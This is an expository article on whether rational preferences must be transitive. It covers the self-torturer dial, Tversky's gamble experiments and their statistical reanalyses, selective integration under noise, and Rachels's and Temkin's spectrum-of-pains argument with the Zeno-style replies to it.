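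Alice prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2, but she prefers 0 to 3. If she always moves to the setting she prefers, she goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. She gives some weight to even a single unit of pain. Her preferences form a cycle because the function for pain curves upwards while the function for money is a straight line, and no change of units can make them the same.

This differs from the familiar idea that severe pain is disproportionately bad, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that being at pain level n is as bad as losing n² units of money. Each setting then has its own value, 2.5n − n², which comes to 0, 1.5, 1 and −1.5 for settings 0 to 3, so the preferences are transitive. Alice should stop after one turn, because the second makes the pain worse by 3 and pays only 2.5. In the cyclic case, the second turn has a weight of only 1, the same as the first, because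 the weight depends on how far apart the two pains are, regardless of how bad either of them is.

So an argument that pain gets worse faster and faster does not support Alice's cycle. She would need a reason to let the importance of a given pain depend on the other setting she compares it with.

### When similarity fits a fixed order

An agent could follow Rubinstein's procedure and still have transitive preferences, but only under strict conditions. Rubinstein found these conditions for lotteries, and Aizpurua and colleagues extended his results to other options with two dimensions.

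Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and always agree with the second stage of the procedure. Then her standards of similarity almost completely determine her preferences. If x and y now stand for an option's values on the two dimensions, a product u(x)v(y) represents her preferences, apart from some close comparisons. A single number λ sets both standards. Two values of x are similar exactly when the larger of their u-values is at most λ times the smaller, and the same rule applies to y with v.

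The standards have to match because the procedure would otherwise conflict with the product. Suppose values of x counted as similar up to a factor of 3, but values of y only up to a factor of 2. If one option is better than another by a factor of 2.9 on x and worse by a factor of 2.1 on y, the procedure ignores x and rejects that option, even though its product is higher. To fit a transitive order, the procedure must never ignore a difference that is worth more than one it acts on.

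Aizpurua and colleagues regard their main conclusions as negative. They had introduced similarity to describe the limits of perception, but it follows that two people with the same powers of perception must have almost the same preferences. Over much of the range of options, these preferences also respond to differences that those people supposedly cannot perceive. Xavier Vilà's *On the Intransitivity of Preferences Consistent with Similarity Relations* (1998) showed that when options have more than two dimensions, ordering them by similarity always produces violations of transitivity.

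In the second stage, Alice prefers each setting to the one below it, so any transitive order that agrees with this stage must rank 1,000 above 0. She could keep both the rule and transitivity only if her third stage also ranked 1,000, which brings a fortune and agony, above 0. Rubinstein makes the general point that the rankings that follow by transitivity from the first two stages are unlikely to fit the third.

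### What speaks for such rules

A rule that sometimes produces cycles may still be worth using. It makes dominance easy to spot, whereas someone who judged each option separately might overlook that one is slightly better in every respect. It also lets people compare like with like. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that Alice compares pain with pain and money with money, so she never has to decide whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort. People often have no settled view about such exchanges. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) count this as another reason to use a rule that doesn't require people to judge them.

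Tversky adds that ignoring small differences makes particular sense when the information is unreliable. An employer who knows that intelligence tests are imprecise may reasonably ignore a gap of less than 3 points and choose the more experienced applicant. Tversky doubts that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. The rule may approximate a person's true preferences very well, and whether it is worth using depends on how often it goes wrong and how much effort it saves.

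A rule that ignores small differences cannot go far wrong in a single choice, because the agent loses at most the value of the difference she ignored. But these losses can add up over a long series of choices in which the ignored differences all point the same way. Tversky notes that people who use approximations assume the world is not designed to take advantage of them, but his experiments and Alice's dial are designed to do that.

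Such situations also arise in everyday life. In another of Tversky's examples, a man intends to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. Each addition seems negligible beside the price of the car, and he ends up buying every accessory, for a total of $2,593. He may then realise that he would rather have the simplest model than pay $504 for the extras.

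Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that similarity-based rules are often sensible. They say Alice is wrong to use one in a situation that exposes its weakness, provided a more reliable method is available and not too burdensome.

### Pricing each setting against a baseline

One argument for revising intransitive preferences is that a person who acts on them will end up badly off. Another is that the preferences change when someone describes the same problem differently, which a rational person's preferences should not do under Kahneman and Tversky's principle of invariance. In *Generalized Similarity Judgments*, Leland (1994) uses an extended version of Rubinstein's procedure to explain why people violate both invariance and transitivity, which fits the suggestion that the two faults have the same source.

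In Voorhoeve and Binmore's alternative description, Alice compares each setting with a baseline, setting 0, instead of with its neighbour. She asks how much money she would have to receive at 0 to be indifferent between staying there and moving to the other setting. She considers the settings out of order, so that she never sees two similar ones in a row.

Suppose Alice would be indifferent between moving to setting 11, where she has $110,000 and occasional slight discomfort, and staying at 0 with a payment of $60,000. The price of setting 11 is then $60,000. She would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749, where she has $7,490,000 and is always in great or very great pain, so the price of 749 is −$50,000. A higher price means a better setting, so 11 is better than 749. This ranking is transitive because prices are numbers, and it must differ somewhere from Alice's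 original preferences, which are intransitive.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also appeal to what people think when they learn that their choices form a cycle. They report that Tversky's subjects typically saw themselves as "having made a mistake somewhere". But Tversky attributes a remark like this to one subject, who went on to call the lexicographic semiorder a reasonable way to choose. Most subjects did say that people's preferences should be transitive. This is some evidence that they accepted the axiom, but it doesn't show which choices they would have given up.

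### Why the prices should overrule the pairs

Any method that assigns a number to each setting produces a transitive ranking, however arbitrary the numbers are. The transitivity of Alice's prices is therefore no evidence that they are right.

The step from prices to preferences also assumes the disputed axiom. Alice is indifferent between setting 11 and staying at 0 with an extra $60,000. She prefers that to staying at 0 and paying $50,000, which she finds as good as setting 749. To conclude that she should prefer 11 to 749, we must assume that preference and indifference carry over from one comparison to the next. The appeal to invariance has a similar weakness. Someone with cyclic preferences could give the same answer about settings 10 and 11 however they were described. Under the new method, she compares each of them with something else, and a critic of transitivity expects that to make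 a difference.

The four-setting example shows how serious this is. Suppose Alice sets her prices by the same rule as before, weighting a difference of d units of pain by d². The table gives the price of each setting from each baseline.

| Baseline | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
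| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a transitive ranking, but each recommends a different setting. The cycle is now in her choice of baseline rather than in her preferences.

Voorhoeve and Binmore anticipate some of this. They warn that the method does not work for settings close to the baseline, and they tell Alice to check the results by comparing distant settings, such as 11 and 749, directly and by repeating the exercise from a baseline of 1,000. When the answers conflict, she should ask which of her judgements she trusts more and revise the others until they agree. Their model for this is the statistician Leonard Savage, whose first answers to Allais's choices contradicted his own theory. Savage revised them after looking at the problem in another form, although the first answers still attracted him.

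These checks can fail, so passing them provides evidence beyond the numbers themselves. A direct comparison of 11 with 749 does not rely on a chain of preferences, and it could have contradicted the prices. If Alice gets the same ranking from several distant baselines and from direct comparisons of distant settings, only her judgements about neighbouring settings disagree with it.

But agreement about the ranking may not be enough. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 100 and pain still counts by the square of the difference. Setting 20 is better than 21 whether Alice uses 0 or 100 as the baseline, so the ranking passes the check. But it is better by 38.5 units of money from 0 and by 156.5 from 100. A unit of pain seems to matter more the further away the baseline is. If Alice follows the advice to judge the lowest settings from a distant baseline, she will refuse even the first turn, which brings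 2.5 units of money for a pain she weights at 1. A critic could fairly say that the distant comparisons exaggerate the pain.

Another Alice gives every unit of pain a weight of 3 but ignores a difference of a single unit. She also accepts each turn when it is offered alone and rejects any two together. When she compares settings 20 and 21 each with setting 0, 20 comes out better by half a unit of money, and comparing each with setting 100 gives the same figure. This is what one would expect if her comparisons of distant settings reflected a stable view about pain and her comparisons of neighbouring settings left part of it out.

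A better check would therefore look at the amounts as well as the ranking. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's illustration, the gap between settings 11 and 749 is $110,000 when measured from setting 0 but $1.5 million when measured from setting 1,000. From 1,000, Alice would need another $2 million to match setting 11 and $500,000 to match 749. This difference does not necessarily make her inconsistent, because an extra dollar may matter much less to someone who already has $10 million. But she would have to allow for that before she could tell whether the two baselines agree.

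Voorhoeve and Binmore exclude comparisons of neighbouring settings from the checks because such comparisons invite similarity-based reasoning. They need a reason for this exclusion that does not assume transitivity, and the best one comes from their description of the rule. If Alice ignores the extra pain, she has never judged that $10,000 makes up for it. Since she cares about pain, this is a good reason for her to reconsider, even if she has no opinion about transitivity. It has less force against someone who takes the pain into account every time and thinks that small differences matter disproportionately little.

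Some evidence suggests that relying on similarity also leads people to make mistakes by standards other than transitivity. Voorhoeve and colleagues had 82 people choose which of two groups of patients a health service should help, and about two-fifths seemed to use a similarity-based rule. When the harms looked similar and the numbers of patients did not, the rule favoured the larger group, even where its members were better off and helping them did less good in total. No standard theory of distributive justice supports that choice. A critic may answer that taking $10,000 for a slight pain is not a mistake by any comparable standard, so the result gives Alice reason to suspect similarity-based choices but does not show that this one is mistaken.

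Someone who still feels torn after all these checks might try to do without a single ranking. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent by two relations. One contains only the comparisons she finds easy, and it is transitive but may leave some options unranked. The other records what she would choose from each pair, and it is complete but may not be transitive. The two must fit together, so if she easily ranks A at least as high as B and would choose B over C, she must also be willing to choose A over C. This condition restricts how Alice's preferences can be described in the example with four settings. If she found it easy to rank 0 above 3, then her choice of 3 over 2 would require her to be willing to choose 0 over 2, but she strictly prefers 2. She would therefore have to treat the comparison between 0 and 3 as hard, even though that comparison was supposed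 to show that she should not go all the way.

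## Experiments on whether people's choices form cycles

Decision rules that ignore small differences produce cycles only with certain options, so experimenters have to construct the options carefully to observe cycles. Tversky constructed such options in 1969, and psychologists still disagree about what he found. People often answer differently when the same choice comes up again, which makes it hard to tell cyclic preferences from transitive ones that vary.

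### Tversky's gambles

In his main experiment, Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of the following gambles, each of which paid either the prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked much alike, whereas the 25-cent difference in the prize was easy to see. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between a and e by the chance of winning, which would produce a cycle.

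To find such people, he invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. Eight usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually took e over a. Someone choosing at random would meet this criterion about 16 per cent of the time, so about three of the 18 would have met it by chance.

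The eight students came back once a week for five weeks, and over that time each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, each student played for real money one of the gambles they had chosen.

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. By this standard six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant on Tversky's test for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent.

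Another student described his method afterwards. When two gambles differed only a little, he chose the higher prize, and when they differed a lot, he chose the better chance of winning. He did not think this could make his choices intransitive, though he was not sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

In a second experiment, 36 students compared college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed a similar screening, and Tversky then designed new applicant profiles for each of them, based on the differences that student seemed to ignore. About 31 per cent of the triples in their choices formed cycles. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and a few emphatically denied making them and asked to see the record.

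The cycles depended on the spacing of the options. Tversky gave another 36 students the preliminary test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion with the original gambles, and eight did when the prizes were closer together. When the gaps between the probabilities were twice as large, six did, which is about what random choice would produce.

### Majority cycles without cyclic preferences

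Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x when offered x and y. Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

A person who violates weak stochastic transitivity has a majority cycle. For example, they might choose x over y, y over z and z over x, each more than half the time. Tversky took such cycles to show that people's choices were not just randomly inconsistent.

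Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that this does not follow. In their example, a student often asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days:

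| Day | Order by distance, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Each of the three orders is transitive, but two put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found the same pattern in voting, where a majority can have cyclic preferences even though no individual voter does. Here, the adviser's orders on different days correspond to the orders of different voters.

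Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a mixture model. On each occasion the person has some transitive order without ties, but the order may change from one occasion to the next, and the orders can occur with any probabilities. The model still rules out some patterns, because it implies the triangle inequality for any three options:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

If the person has to choose one option from each pair, P(z, x) = 1 − P(x, z), so the inequality is equivalent to P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2. A mixture of transitive orders must satisfy this because each order contains at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the average over the orders is also at most two. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2. If she had followed the same cycle 70 per cent of the time on each pair, they would have added up to 2.1, and no mixture of transitive orders could explain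 her choices. With up to five options, a mixture can explain a set of choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy all the triangle inequalities.

A person can also violate the triangle inequality when their majority choices don't form a cycle. Another adviser in the example chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the inequality's limit of 1.

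### The reanalyses

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne pointed out a separate problem with Tversky's statistics. His significance test used a standard distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the best-fitting values lie on the boundary of the values they allow. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, when Iverson and Falmagne used the correct distribution, only one of the majority cycles remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of Iverson and Falmagne's paper in twenty years, compared with over 600 of Tversky's.

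They then tested Tversky's data against the mixture model. Six of the eight students had choice frequencies that broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. The first student, for example, broke six of the inequalities, all by small amounts. In his worst triple, he chose a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times, which makes 43 choices in the direction of the cycle. The mixture model allows an average of up to 40, and an excess of three could easily be due to chance. A joint test of the inequalities gave a p-value of 0.34 for this student.

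Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with the prizes raised to 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. One student violated the mixture model significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. This is no more than expected from false positives alone.

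These results show that Tversky's data do not prove that anyone had cyclic preferences, though some people may have had them. Suppose a person always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but chooses wrongly a third of the time. Her choices will follow the cycle two-thirds of the time on each pair, exactly like the adviser's, so the triangle inequality cannot distinguish them, however many times the choices are repeated. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit the data, but they favour their own model because it is simpler.

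To tell whether a person's answers vary because of day-to-day changes in preference or random mistakes, researchers can offer the same choice more than once in one sitting. If preferences change only from day to day, the person should give the same answer each time, whereas random mistakes should often lead to different answers. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice twice in each of 30 sessions and estimated an error rate for each choice and person.

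The mixture explanation also requires some odd preferences in Tversky's experiment. The first student chose e over a 85 per cent of the time and a over c 70 per cent of the time. If he always had a transitive order, he must have held both preferences at least 55 per cent of the time, and so ranked c last of the three. But c lies between the other two in both prize and chance of winning. It would never come last for a student who looked only at the prizes or only at the chances, or for an expected utility maximiser who was neutral or averse to risk. Someone who switched between these attitudes would not produce figures like his. With only 20 choices per pair, his true frequencies may have been less extreme, but the rule that his fellow student described fits the figures more naturally than the mixture model does.

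Two other findings favour Tversky's account. His test ignored the direction of the cycles and which gambles they involved, but all the violations were in the direction he had predicted, and nearly all were between the gambles he had predicted. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of his data, and Tversky's did best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixture models like theirs.

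### Why a rule that produces cycles may suit a noisy mind

If some people do choose in cycles, they may be using a method that works well on other choices. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues argue for one such method, which they call selective integration, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016). The chooser compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the values, but gives less weight to the lower value in each comparison.

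Suppose that three job candidates are scored on three equally important attributes. A scores 30, 20 and 10, B scores 20, 10 and 30, and C scores 10, 30 and 20, so each has a total of 60. If the chooser compares two candidates at a time and halves the lower score on each attribute, A beats B by 55 (30 + 20 + 5) to 45 (10 + 5 + 30). B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, because in each pair one candidate wins on two of the three attributes.

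In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars and judged which stream had the higher bars on average. In some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the higher bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that stream a little over 60 per cent of the time, and with three such streams their choices tended to form a cycle. A similar tendency appeared when the bars were shown more slowly, so speed alone does not explain it.

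A fourth experiment tested individuals more strictly. Each of 21 people chose between three candidates in pairs, 162 times per pair, with bars showing each candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience. Eleven people had significant majority cycles, but only three significantly violated the triangle inequality. Tsetsos and colleagues consider the triangle inequality test too conservative here, because random errors can hide a real cycle by moving the choice frequencies towards one half.

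Clintin Davis-Stober, who also reanalysed Tversky's data, and his co-authors criticised the study in a comment. Davis-Stober, Park and colleagues (2016) published the comment's data and code. The dispute was about whether the cycles could result from combining choices across trials. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016), Tsetsos and colleagues denied that they could and argued that the real departure from rational choice theory is that people's estimate of one option's attributes depends on the option beside it.

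Ignoring part of the evidence can improve accuracy if the chooser also makes errors while adding up the values. Tsetsos and colleagues call these errors late noise. In one of their simulations, the chooser sees twelve pairs of values, which average 100 for the better option and 95 for the worse one, with a standard deviation of 10. The proportions of correct choices are roughly as follows.

| Method | No late noise | Late noise with a standard deviation of 15 at each step |
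|---|---|---|
| Add up all values in full | 89 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Halve the lower value in each pair | 86 per cent | 84 per cent |

Halving the lower values sometimes makes the worse option look better, which explains the small loss in the first column. But it also widens the average gap between the two totals from 60 to about 207, so addition errors are less likely to reverse the result.

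This argument depends on where the noise enters and on what else the chooser could do. If most of the noise is in the perception of each value, adding everything up is better. Giving more weight to all the values equally might be better still, but Tsetsos and colleagues assume that the brain's limited resources prevent this. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, investigate where the noise enters by asking people which of two sequences of numbers has the larger sum.

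People with more late noise seem to use selective integration more, with correlations ranging from 0.52 to 0.81 across the four experiments. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, a later study, also found a positive correlation between selective integration and noisier decisions. But a correlation does not show that people adopt selective integration because it compensates for noise. Less attentive participants, for instance, might both make more errors and neglect more evidence.

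### How common cycles are

Whether people's choices appear to form cycles depends on the test. The table gives the number of people with statistically significant results in the three experiments that gave each person the same few choices many times.

| Experiment | People | Majority cycle | Triangle inequality violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles | 8, selected from 18 | 5 by his test, 1 after correction | 1 |
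| Regenwetter and colleagues, updated version of Tversky's gambles | 18, unselected | not the test used | 1 |
| Tsetsos and colleagues, candidates shown as bars | 21, unselected | 11 | 3 |

How the options are presented also matters, as Tversky had expected. He compared two kinds of election campaign. A voter is more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate if each one sets out their views on all the issues. If the campaign instead goes issue by issue, the voter is more likely to compare the candidates on each issue separately, which can lead to cycles.

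*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) supports this prediction. Its three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, showed each choice on a single display to avoid the problems of presenting values in sequence. Some participants violated transitivity even by the stricter method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easy to combine the attributes of each option. An earlier paper on the same subject, *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, reports more violations when the display grouped the information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option. Preferences that drift over time would not obviously explain, on their own, why the layout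 matters so much, which suggests that at least some cycles come from the way people compare options.

Response times can also help to identify nontransitive preferences. People usually take longer to decide when they are close to indifferent, so response times help to distinguish a real preference from a lucky or careless answer. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, combined response times with choice frequencies in two data sets. Where they could identify the underlying preferences, 19 per cent of cycles in one data set and 14 per cent in the other involved nontransitive preferences rather than noise.

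Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, found systematic violations of transitivity even when the lotteries differed considerably. In one set, each lottery had three equally likely prizes, in pounds: 15, 15 and 3 for X; 10, 10 and 10 for Y; and 27, 5 and 5 for Z. If someone plays two of these lotteries independently, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. A person who always prefers the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

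This evidence suggests that a minority of people have cyclic preferences over options designed to produce them. We can't infer from these experiments how often cycles occur in ordinary life, where options aren't chosen to produce them. Everyday cycles would also be easy to miss because, as Tversky observes, someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y seldom compares z with x, which may no longer be available.

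### What the frequency of cycles implies about rationality

Showing that cycles are rare would do little to defend transitivity. Critics such as Quinn can accept that most people's preferences are transitive most of the time, since they need only one series in which a reasonable person's preferences are not. Tversky's gambles are also not a close substitute for such a series, because they involve a few dollars and a chain of five options, whereas Quinn's self-torturer faces a thousand steps and a lifetime of pain.

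People may regard their own cycles as errors, so even evidence that cycles were common would not be enough to show that the critic is right. Tversky cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which people tended to revise their choices when they saw that the choices were intransitive. Such revisions are better evidence than the original choices of what standard people accept, although people may make them only because transitivity sounds obvious.

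The argument from noise seems more promising for the critic because it gives a reason to choose in a way that leads to cycles. Whether such choices are rational depends partly on what "rational" means. Veit uses the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between rationality as good reasoning, as consistent choice and as behaviour that maximises biological fitness. Selective integration is not rational in the sense of consistent choice, but it might be in the sense of fitness if it usually leads an animal or a person to better options.

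However, Tsetsos and colleagues judge the method by how often it identifies the stream with the higher average, and "has a higher average than" is transitive. The averages were equal in the trials that produced cycles, so participants lost nothing by choosing in a cycle. Their argument can justify using a method that sometimes produces cycles, as Tversky's point about approximations did, but it relies on a transitive standard of what is better.

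## The spectrum of pains and the comparison with Zeno's Achilles

The self-torturer case is a reason to doubt that a reasonable person's preferences must be transitive. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin raise the same doubt about "better than" itself. Their best-known case, which compares pains of different intensity and duration, is a spectrum argument. It goes from one extreme case to its opposite in steps, each combining a slight loss in one dimension with a large change in another. The case is only about which pains are worse than others. Nobody in it makes a series of choices, so Quinn's advice to pick a plan and keep to it doesn't help.

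### Rachels's series

Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*, lists 26 outcomes, each consisting of one person's pain.

| Outcome | Duration | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | slightly or somewhat less than in A |
| C | 10,000 years | slightly less than in B |
| D | 1 million years | slightly less than in C |
| … | … | … |
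| Y | 10⁴⁸ years | mild, and slightly less than in X |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | slightly less than in Y |

Rachels starts with A, a year of excruciating agony. Each pain from B to Z is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts 100 times as long, and Rachels thinks the extra duration more than outweighs the drop in intensity. So B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on for 25 steps. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. But Z is only a mild pain, and Rachels judges a mild pain of any duration better than a year of excruciating agony.

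Temkin's version, which he credits to Rachels, compares very long lives and only doubles the duration each time. The first life contains two years of excruciating torture, the second contains four years of torture almost as intense, and the series eventually reaches an annoying hangnail that lasts perhaps thousands of years. Those numbers don't quite fit together, because twelve doublings already turn two years into more than 8,000, and a dozen steps seem too few to get from torture to a hangnail if each pain is almost as bad as the last. A hundred steps would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ years. Temkin can accept that, because he believes that no length of time would make the hangnail worse than the torture. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, points out that Temkin also lets anyone who doubts that doubling is enough multiply the duration by five, ten, or whatever it takes.

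Carlson traces arguments of this shape back at least to the economist Roy Harrod in 1936, and Derek Parfit explored them in 1984, but neither man concluded that betterness is not transitive. Temkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, he says he has shown several compelling views to be incompatible, and that he is reluctant to give up any of them, including transitivity.

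One of Temkin's explanations for why betterness might not be transitive, which Rachels takes up, is that different factors may matter in different comparisons. Duration might decide between two pains of nearly the same intensity, but count for little between agony and a mild pain because the difference in intensity is so great. The student in Tversky's experiment chose in a similar way, comparing gambles by their prizes when the chances of winning were close and by those chances when they were far apart. Rachels and Temkin, however, are describing what makes one outcome better than another, not a shortcut for choosing.

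### Three claims behind the series

Both philosophers also defend the argument with general claims, which Carlson numbers from 1 to 3. Names make them easier to follow:

1. The trade-off claim: however intense and long an unpleasant experience is, it is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. The spectrum claim: unpleasant experiences that people can tell apart range all the way from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
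3. The mild-pain claim: very mild discomfort, for any length of time, is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Rachels and Temkin assume that the trade-off and spectrum claims together guarantee a finite series like the one in the table, in which each pain is worse than the one before and the last is very mild. Transitivity would then make the last pain worse than the first, which would contradict the mild-pain claim.

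### Steps that never arrive

In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (2003), Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that a person could accept all three claims and still have transitive preferences. They call the argument against transitivity a version of Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

In a paradox by Zeno, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. He must first reach the place where the tortoise started, but by then it has moved on, so he must run to its new position, and so on (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Zeno's Paradoxes*). If the head start is 100 metres and Achilles runs ten times as fast as the tortoise, he is 100 metres behind, then 10, then 1, then a tenth of a metre. He is still behind at every stage, so Zeno concluded that he never catches up. But all these stages lie within the first 111⅑ metres of the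 run, and Achilles draws level at the end of that distance.

In the argument about pain, mild discomfort corresponds to the tortoise. Even if from every pain one can move to a slightly less intense pain that is worse because it lasts longer, repeating this step may never lead to mild discomfort, because the drops in intensity may keep shrinking. Rachels and Temkin would then be making nearly the reverse of Zeno's mistake, since they assume that the series reaches mild discomfort, while Zeno inferred that Achilles never catches the tortoise.

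Zeno's Dichotomy paradox is an even closer match to the spectrum of pains. A runner covers half the distance to a goal, then half of what remains, and so on, and is still short of the goal at every stage. According to *Space, Time, and Motion*, the Dichotomy differs from the Achilles mainly in that the goal is fixed, as is the intensity of a mild discomfort.

A formula invented for illustration shows how the three claims can be true together without a cycle. Let i be the intensity of a pain, with 1 as the lowest level, and let d be its duration in years. Suppose that its badness is

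d/(1 + d) + (i − 1)d.

The first term approaches 1 as the pain goes on but never reaches it. At intensity 1 the second term is zero, so the mildest discomfort has a badness below 1 however long it lasts. At any higher intensity the second term grows without limit as the pain goes on. The sequence starts with two years at intensity 10, and each step halves the distance between the intensity and 1 while tripling the duration.

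| Steps taken | Intensity | Duration in years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 18 | 41.4 |
| 10 | 1.009 | 118,098 | 1,039 |

Each step makes things worse, because halving one factor and tripling the other multiplies the second term by 1.5, and the first term also rises a little. But the intensity never reaches 1, and two years at intensity 10 are worse than any duration at intensity 1, so the mild-pain claim holds. The trade-off claim also holds for every pain for which a less intense one exists. "Worse than" is transitive because badness is a number.

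A drop from 10 to 5.5 is not slight, but the example also works with smaller steps. Suppose each step cuts the intensity's distance from 1 by 1 per cent and makes the pain 2 per cent longer. The pain still gets worse every time, because 0.99 × 1.02 is greater than 1. The first step is then from 10 to 9.91, and the series still never reaches 1.

Transitivity alone cannot link the first pain to the pain of intensity 1. Applying it repeatedly links the first pain to the thousandth or the millionth, but the pain of intensity 1 is not in the series. Achilles catches the tortoise at a definite point, but the series of pains has no comparable end point, because the duration grows without limit as the intensity approaches 1.

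### One step size or many

Erik Carlson, who also revised the self-torturer case, replied in 2005. Carlson accepts that Voorhoeve and Binmore have found a flaw but considers it merely technical, because the trade-off claim has two readings:

- On the variable-step reading, for every pain there is some small drop in intensity that a longer duration can outweigh.
- On the fixed-step reading, there is some small drop in intensity that a longer duration can outweigh for every pain.

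The readings differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but this matters a great deal. That every lock has a key does not mean that one key opens every lock. In symbols, if (i, d) is a pain of intensity i and duration d, the readings are:

Variable step: for all (i, d), there are ε > 0 and n such that (i − ε, nd) is worse than (i, d).

The fixed-step assumption is that there is an ε > 0 such that, for every pain (i, d) of intensity i and duration d, there is an n for which (i − ε, nd) is worse than (i, d).

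The variable-step reading allows ε to differ from pain to pain, so the drops can shrink. In Carlson's own example, x is the intensity of extreme pain, y is that of very mild discomfort, x is more than twice y, and there is a level y + x/n for every whole number n above 1. If x is 10 and y is 1, these levels are 6, 4.33, 3.5, 3 and so on. There is always a next level, and every level is above 1.

The argument is valid on the fixed-step reading. Each step lowers the intensity by the same amount, ε, so the number of steps is the distance from x to y divided by ε, rounded up if necessary. With a step of 0.01, getting from 10 to 1 takes 900 steps. Each step produces a worse pain than the one before, so by transitivity the last pain is worse than the first. This contradicts the mild-pain claim, according to which the last pain is better.

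The invented formula satisfies the variable-step reading but not the fixed-step one. For any step size ε, a pain of intensity 1 + ε that lasts 1/ε years has a total badness above 1, because the formula's second term is exactly 1. One more step lowers the intensity to 1, where no duration is that bad. If ε is 0.01, for example, a century at intensity 1.01 has a badness of about 1.99, which even an endless pain of intensity 1 would not match. From a start of two years at intensity 10, each of the first 899 steps could make things worse. The 900th step, though no larger than the others, would reduce the badness from more than 18.7 to less than 1.

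### Which reading the argument needs

Carlson finds slight evidence that Temkin intended a fixed step, since Temkin writes that the intensity goes down "slowly, but steadily". But the argument's proponents may adopt any plausible reading that makes it valid. Carlson thinks the fixed-step claim is just as plausible, though it is logically stronger.

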